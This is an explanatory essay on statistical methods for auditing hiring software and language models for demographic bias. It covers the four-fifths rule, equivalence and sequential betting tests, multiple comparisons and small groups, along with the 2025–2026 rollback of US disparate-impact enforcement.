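Federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, which the four-fifths rule was designed to sort. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped it from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. The EEOC had already taken down its advice on such tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023), which warned employers that the four-fifths rule was no substitute for a significance test.

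The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. On its reading of Title VII, disparate impact is only a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. They could still use statistics as evidence of intent.

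According to the opinion, nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group. This is statistically fair, since two groups, like two treatments, almost never have exactly the same rate. It would be a strong objection to a law that punished employers for significant differences alone. But Title VII lets employers justify their practices, and the disagreement is over how good the justification must be.

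The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, and that defendants will probably start using the department's arguments. Private lawsuits continue. In May 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in a case against Workday, a maker of hiring software, that applicants aged 40 and over across the country could join a claim that its tools screened out older people. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, which comes under a different statute.

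The federal government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own rules on 31 July 2026 (NT Lakis, 2026). The EEOC planned to rescind its version in November, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in the autumn that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Employers would lose an official method for showing that a selection procedure is job-related, but people could still sue over the procedure's effects. An impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore unlikely to bring a federal investigation now, but it can still help a private plaintiff or a state agency.

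### Audit rules elsewhere

Few other laws specify which statistical method auditors should use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, but it does not specify a test or threshold. New York State's insurance regulator advised insurers in 2024 to check their automated systems with several measures, including impact ratios and z-tests, but it did not set thresholds either.

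Colorado's insurance regulator was more specific in a draft rule for life insurers circulated in 2023. Insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, then used regression to compare approval rates while allowing for a few permitted factors, such as age. They would have had to investigate further only if a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was significant at the 0.05 level. If the same two conditions applied to hiring, neither invented audit would lead to an investigation. The small firm's 15-point gap is not significant, and the large employer's gap, though significant, is only 2 points.

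## How the criticisms apply to audits

Most of the criticisms of significance tests also apply to audits, but a company whose hiring software is audited gains from a non-significant result, whereas a drug company running a trial gains from a significant one. The 5% limit on false alarms protects patients from useless drugs in a trial, but in an audit it protects the software's owner from a wrongful accusation, and any bias that the test misses harms applicants.

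### Too few people

Suppose software selects 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.80. An auditor who checks 50 people of each sex will find no significant difference 83% of the time. With 400 of each, the figure falls to 18%. A software owner who can influence how many records the auditor sees therefore has a reason to keep the number low. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, warn that researchers who check educational software may take a non-significant result as evidence of fairness when the group was too small.

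An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because the software passes only if the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, propose a test that draws on the methods for comparing generic drugs with the originals. If auditors also borrow the drug regulators' limits, the 90% interval for the impact ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Auditors calculate that interval on a logarithmic scale. For groups A and B with n applicants and selection rate p, the standard error of the log ratio is

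$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_A}{n_A\,p_A}+\frac{1-p_B}{n_B\,p_B}}.$$

For the small firm in the invented audits, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.34, and the 90% interval around its ratio of 0.70 runs from 0.40 to 1.23. The data narrowly rule out a ratio of 1.25 or more (p = 0.046) but are far from ruling out one of 0.80 or less (p = 0.65), so the audit has shown neither fairness nor unfairness. The large employer's interval runs from 0.95 to 0.97, so it passes easily, even though its gap is highly statistically significant.

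Passing takes a lot of data. Even if the small firm had selected exactly half of each group, its interval would have run from 0.64 to 1.57. Software that treats two groups identically needs about 340 people per group for an 80% chance of passing if it selects half of each group, and about 3,100 if it selects only 10%.

The limits themselves are questionable. Nobody has shown that a 20% shortfall in job interviews is too small to matter, and a limit on selection rates can miss a large difference in rejection rates when nearly everyone is selected. In the Boston hair-test case, the ratio of pass rates was 0.99, well within the limits, yet Black officers tested positive about four times as often as white officers. An auditor in such a case should also set a limit for rejection rates.

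Reporting an interval doesn't prevent the misreading unless the auditor considers its whole width. Choi and colleagues built a model to predict which students would graduate. Among students who dropped out, it wrongly predicted graduation for a larger share of women than men, a difference of 6.3 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 15.3. They concluded that they could not reject equal error rates, but they could not reject a gap of 15 points either. Elsewhere they suggest that a wide interval containing zero might let one "cautiously interpret the model as fair", which is the mistake they warn against with p-values.

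### Small gaps in large audits

Auditors of language models can collect data on the large employer's scale cheaply, because they can write the applications themselves. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made 24,024 pairs of CVs for 6,006 real American job postings. The CVs in each pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers asked each of 14 models whether every candidate should get a phone interview, yes or no. The table shows six of the models, with impact ratios calculated from the published rates.

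| Model and release date | Interview rate | Gap in points (95% interval); positive favours white names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 0.93 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 1.00 |
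| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 0.98 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise the change of direction. The one model from 2023 favoured white names, while nine of the 13 later ones significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a Bonferroni correction. The sizes of the gaps are less alarming. If a gap under 1 percentage point is too small to matter, nine of the 14 models have a 95% interval entirely within that limit, including five with significant gaps. Three models have intervals entirely beyond the limit, and two have intervals that cross it. For comparison, an earlier field experiment that sent applications to large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

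The same study shows how much the result of the four-fifths rule depends on the overall interview rate. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, offered interviews to about 22% of men and 28% of women. The gap was 5.8 points and the ratio was 0.79, which fails the rule. If the model had offered interviews to about 91% of candidates, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.94.

A gap that is tiny for each applicant can still affect many people. If a million people from each of the two groups applied through Gemma-4-31B, a gap of 0.67 percentage points would mean 6,700 fewer interviews for one group than for the other. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about the scores, from 0 to 100, that GPT-3.5 gave to about 361,000 invented CVs. Black men scored 0.30 points lower on average than white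 men with similar qualifications. Because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, that is like 6 in every 100 candidates losing five points. If an employer took only those scoring 80 or more, about 35% of candidates, a Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a similar white man's.

An and colleagues also report a significant result that is misleading on its own. Women and Black men together scored 0.099 points higher than white men (p < 0.05). The p-value is correct, but the comparison should not have been made, because it averages a gain for women of both races with the loss for Black men.

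### Seventy comparisons

An auditor who compares 14 groups on five measures, such as selection rates and error rates, makes 70 comparisons. If the software is perfectly fair and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or 97%, and the expected number is 3.5. In practice the same people count towards several measures, so the comparisons overlap and the chance is usually lower.

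The Bonferroni correction limits the false alarms, but in an audit it benefits the accused party because it also makes real differences harder to detect. With 400 men and 400 women selected at rates of 50% and 40%, an ordinary test has 82% power. If it is one of 70 corrected tests, its power is about 30%. An owner with something to hide could therefore ask for an audit that looks more thorough and fill it with irrelevant comparisons.

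In *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang recommends naming a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for multiple testing among them, and treating the rest as exploratory. An auditor who finds something alarming in the exploratory results would check it in new data before making a serious accusation. This seems the best compromise, provided someone other than the software's owner chooses the main comparisons. The auditor should still publish the other results, because an owner can also mislead by reporting only the measure on which the software does best.

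Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the software must pass all of them. Software with one ratio outside the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But fair software has 70 chances to fail. To have an 80% chance of passing 70 independent comparisons, it would need a 99.7% chance of passing each. At selection rates of 50%, that takes about 850 people per group, compared with 340 for an 80% chance of passing a single comparison.

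### When the records contain every decision

The intervals so far are calculated as if the audited decisions were a sample. But an employer's log usually contains every decision for the year, and the large employer selected 50% of group A and 48% of group B. If the question is what happened to those 100,000 people, there is no sampling error and the gap is exactly 2 points. Likewise, the small firm would have selected 3 more people from group B at group A's rate, however wide the interval is.

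The interval matters when the question is what the software would do to other applicants. It is calculated as if last year's applicants were a random draw from a longer stream of similar people. That assumption is reasonable for a stable job market and doubtful if the employer has since changed where it advertises. Auditors can also use a p-value to test how the decisions came about. When the Supreme Court calculated standard deviations for the Texas juries, it had the full list of names and was asking whether random selection could plausibly have produced that list.

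A study of real hiring data from Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with computer games, addressed a question of this second kind. According to Fortune (2026), 4% of people who applied for 10 positions were screened out of all of them, more than chance would predict if each employer had decided independently. The employers' decisions were not independent, because Pymetrics stores an applicant's scores and reuses them for up to 330 days, so rejecting the hypothesis of independence is no surprise. The useful figure is the difference between 4% and the share that independent decisions would have produced, because it measures how many more people are shut out of every job when scores are reused.

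With language models, the auditor also has to decide which kinds of variation to include. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so repeating a question should produce the same answer. They calculated their intervals by repeatedly redrawing the 6,006 job postings at random, which shows how the gap might differ with other postings of the same kind. The intervals don't cover changes in the instructions or the style of CV, which may matter more. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that most of the five models in the later version of An and colleagues' study gave Black men lower scores. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Each study had plenty of data, so chance is unlikely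 to explain the disagreement.

Redrawing whole postings, as Gao and colleagues did, also avoids the common error of treating related results as independent. If an auditor fills in each of 10 CV templates with 100 names, the 1,000 results are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about CVs in general. Wang advises redrawing templates instead of individual results, and reporting the number of templates.

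### Checking software while it runs

Software and the pool of applicants both change, so a single audit soon goes out of date. But checking every month with an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks at a trial's data do. If an auditor tests each month's decisions separately at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm about fair software within two years is 71%. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested successive batches of credit and census data this way, and the false-alarm rate exceeded 50% in some set-ups.

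Their alternative lets the auditor look after every decision. Imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets that the software favours group A. Decisions arrive in pairs, one from each group, scored 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection. Before seeing a pair, the sceptic chooses a stake λ (lambda), and the pair then multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

$$1+\lambda\,(\text{A's result}-\text{B's result}).$$

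With a stake of 0.3, wealth grows by 30% when the software selects the person from A and rejects the one from B, and shrinks by 30% when it does the reverse. It stays the same if both get the same result. When the two groups have equal selection rates, gains and losses are equally likely, so the sceptic cannot expect to profit. The chance that the wealth ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore stop and declare a disparity as soon as the wealth reaches £20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The running wealth is an e-value, like the ones in the proposed scheme for licensing drugs.

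If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the best stake is 0.3, and the sceptic needs roughly 130 pairs to reach £20. The small firm has only 20 pairs, which would typically leave the sceptic with about £1.60. At rates of 50% and 48%, the best stake is 0.04, and the sceptic needs about 7,500 pairs. The large employer has 50,000. Real auditors don't know the best stake or which group the software favours. Chugg and colleagues' method estimates both from earlier pairs, so it needs somewhat more of them.

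A cruder remedy tests in batches and halves the significance level each time, so the fifth batch needs a p-value of about 0.0016 or less. The betting method almost always found real disparities sooner than this remedy did, at the same false-alarm rate. In one experiment the software switched from fair to unfair after 400 steps, and the betting method still kept its error rate within the limit and detected the change.

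The auditor can also ignore trivial gaps, say those of up to 5 percentage points, by subtracting 0.05 from each difference before applying the stake. The auditor then plays one game for each direction and raises the alarm if either reaches £40, instead of £20. The large employer's gap of 2 points would have at most a 5% chance of ever setting off this alarm.

This method can miss a disparity that lasts only a few weeks, because the disparity may disappear before the sceptic's wealth reaches £20. Wealth below £20 also doesn't show that the software is fair. To track the size of the gap, an auditor needs an interval that stays valid however often they check the data. Statisticians can calculate one by similar methods, though it is wider than an ordinary interval.

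### Biased labels and missing people

More data narrow an interval but do not correct errors in how the outcome is measured. Suppose 5,000 people in each of two groups would do a job well. Managers recognise all of the good workers in group A but underrate a fifth of those in group B. Software trained on the managers' ratings learns to select exactly the people they would have rated highly. In an audit that relies on those ratings, the software would appear to miss no good workers in either group, and with thousands of people, the interval around that zero gap would be very narrow. The software in fact rejects 1,000 good workers from group B and none from group A, a gap of 20 percentage points.

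Unrepresentative records are easier to deal with if the auditor knows how people came to be in them. Chugg and colleagues give more weight to the kinds of people that the sample under-represents. When they drew insurance records unevenly from four regions, the weighting kept false alarms within the limit but made the test slower. To apply this correction, an auditor needs to know, at least roughly, each person's chance of being in the sample. Nobody knows that chance for people who saw no advertisement or gave up halfway through the form.

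Statistical adjustment can hide bias. In Wang's invented example, a system's answers to one group are 1.5 points harsher on a 10-point scale. Adjusting for the difficulty of the group's questions reduces the gap to 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1. The adjusted gap is informative if difficulty is a fair thing to adjust for. But if an auditor of hiring software adjusted for managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings would disappear from the results. Wang recommends publishing both the raw and adjusted gaps and explaining what each means.

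### Small and overlapping groups

Dividing people by race, sex and age at once soon produces groups of only a few people. Choi and colleagues simulated decisions about 1,000 people by software that was equally accurate for everyone. When one group had only 10 members, the middle 90% of its estimated gaps in false positive rates ran from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Some measures cannot be calculated at all, such as how often software rejects good candidates from a group that has no good candidates. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) warn that careless handling of such cases distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes.

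Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose a method based on the group's size. They count the people selected and rejected, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the ordinary test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that starts as if one person had already appeared in each of the four categories, then adds the real counts. The software draws thousands of sets of rates from the posterior, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval.

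This was tried on census data with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each of four groups, the table gives the gap between its rate of favourable predictions and the rate for everyone else.

| Group | People | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Bayesian interval, flat prior | Bayesian interval, prior from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 | −23.6 to 3.7 |
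| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 | −19.6 to 5.2 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 | −17.9 to −12.3 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 | −13.8 to −11.3 |

The ordinary formula gives an absurd result for the group of two. The model made an unfavourable prediction for both girls, so the formula gives a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The flat prior corrects this and gives a suitably wide interval. The interval in the last column is narrower, but its prior comes from the incomes in the training data, so it assumes that past inequality is a good guide to how the model treats the group. An auditor looking for discrimination should be wary of that assumption. In the bottom row, the choice of method makes little difference.

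Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to test. If the software rejects 90% of people overall, rejecting all 35 members of a group only just reaches significance, since the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. In a smaller group, the software could reject everyone without failing the test. Auditors should calculate the minimum group size beforehand and list smaller groups as untestable, not as passing.

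Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing an estimate alone with a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses disparities in large ones. The claim about small groups is convincing, and the size-adaptive test solves that problem. The claim about large groups depends on what counts as a disparity, because the test still checks whether the gap is exactly zero and so would flag the large employer's 2-point gap. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the same intervals with a limit instead of zero.

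An auditor can also use data from the other groups to improve the estimate for a small group. Suppose the average selection rate is 50% and the groups' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The auditor can estimate that spread by subtracting the variation expected by chance from the variation in observed rates, much as van Zwet and colleagues did with the Cochrane trials. A group of 20 people with an observed rate of 35% then gets a pooled estimate of 47.5%, with an interval from about 39% to 56%. A group of 500 with the same observed rate gets 37.5%, because its larger sample gives the observed rate more weight.

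Pooling reduces the errors on average and removes most of the alarming ratios that chance produces among small groups, but it assumes that each group is probably like the rest. If the software really selects only 35% of some small group, the pooled estimate hides most of the harm. Many audits are done to find small groups that fare unusually badly. Auditors should therefore print the raw rate beside the pooled one and treat a large difference as a reason to collect more data.

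### What an estimate-first report contains

An audit report built around estimates would begin with the decision, the period and who counted as an applicant. For each main comparison, it would give the number of people in each group, the gap and the ratio with their intervals, and the limit the auditor set beforehand. For the two invented audits, the core would look like this.

| | Small firm | Large employer |
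|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates (95% interval) | 15 points (−11 to 41) | 2 points (1.4 to 2.6) |
| Impact ratio (90% interval) | 0.70 (0.40 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.97) |
| Extra people from group B selected at group A's rate | 3 | 1,000 |
| Compared with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 | Undecided | Within the limits |
| Next step | Add earlier years or other users' data | Find out what causes the gap and whether the owner can cheaply remove it |

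In the report, the auditor should also list every comparison they made, state where any outcome labels came from, and describe who is missing from the records. None of this requires a p-value, though the auditor could add one for a court that expects it.

Before starting, the auditor should work out how precise the estimate will be. When selection rates are near 50%, measuring the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 people per group, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 4,800. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 770 of its members means collecting about 38,500 applications. Adding more people from the majority helps little, because with only 100 people in the smaller group the margin of error can't fall below about 10 points.

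Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use this calculation to measure bias, rating software as less biased if it takes more data to detect the bias. One face-recognition program correctly matched 93.44% of Black women and 93.78% of Black men, a difference that would take a sample of 88,612 to detect. Another program's rates were 98.00% and 97.67%. The difference was about the same, but detecting it would take a sample of only 33,266, because the program made fewer errors and the difference was larger relative to them. Unlike a p-value, this measure doesn't depend on how much data a particular audit collected. But few people can judge whether a required sample of 88,612 is good or bad, and most would find a difference of a third of a percentage point easier to understand.

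### Whether regulators need a fixed trigger

A regulator with thousands of audits cannot debate each interval. Owners would also argue, after seeing the result, for whichever limit their software met. Defenders of significance tests can therefore argue that audits need a fixed rule even more than science does. Mayo's talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) supports this view, comparing auditors to statisticians who control error rates instead of updating beliefs. It also suggests that reforms such as registering plans in advance may suit AI as well.

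The argument for a fixed rule is sound, but it is not a reason to choose any particular rule. The table compares how often four rules that a regulator could fix in advance would lead to an investigation.

| Investigate if | Equal rates, 50 people per group | Rates of 50% and 35%, 50 per group | Rates of 50% and 48%, 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio is below 0.80 | 26% | 71% | almost never |
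| Gap is significant at 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 52% |
| 90% interval is not wholly between 0.80 and 1.25 | almost always | almost always | almost never |
| 90% interval is wholly outside those limits | under 1% | 14% | almost never |

With rates of 50% and 35% and 5,000 people per group, all four rules would nearly always lead to an investigation, so the choice of rule matters only when data are scarce or the gap is small. The significance test does poorly in both situations. It misses two-thirds of the serious disparities in small audits, and leads to an investigation in half of the large audits with a 2-point gap. The four-fifths rule detects more of the serious disparities but also leads to investigations of a quarter of the small firms that treat both groups alike.

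A regulator could do better by combining the last two rules. It would pass software whose interval lies wholly within the limits, investigate software whose interval lies wholly outside them, and require more data from the owners of all other software. This combined rule is as fixed as a significance test and as easy to apply. The regulator could also vary the evidence it requires with the consequence, and might accept weaker evidence for questioning an owner than for imposing a fine. Because the report includes the interval, a court or a job applicant who thinks 0.80 is too lenient can apply a stricter limit to the same figures.

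The demand for more data is the weak point. If the small firm's 60 applicants represent a typical year, and its software treats both groups identically, the firm would need about 13 years of records for an 80% chance of passing. No regulator could wait that long, and by then the firm would have replaced the software several times. The practical answer is to combine records from all the firms that use the same product, as New York allows, and to make the supplier responsible for collecting them. The combined records would show whether the product is generally fair, but they might not reveal a problem caused by how one firm set it up.
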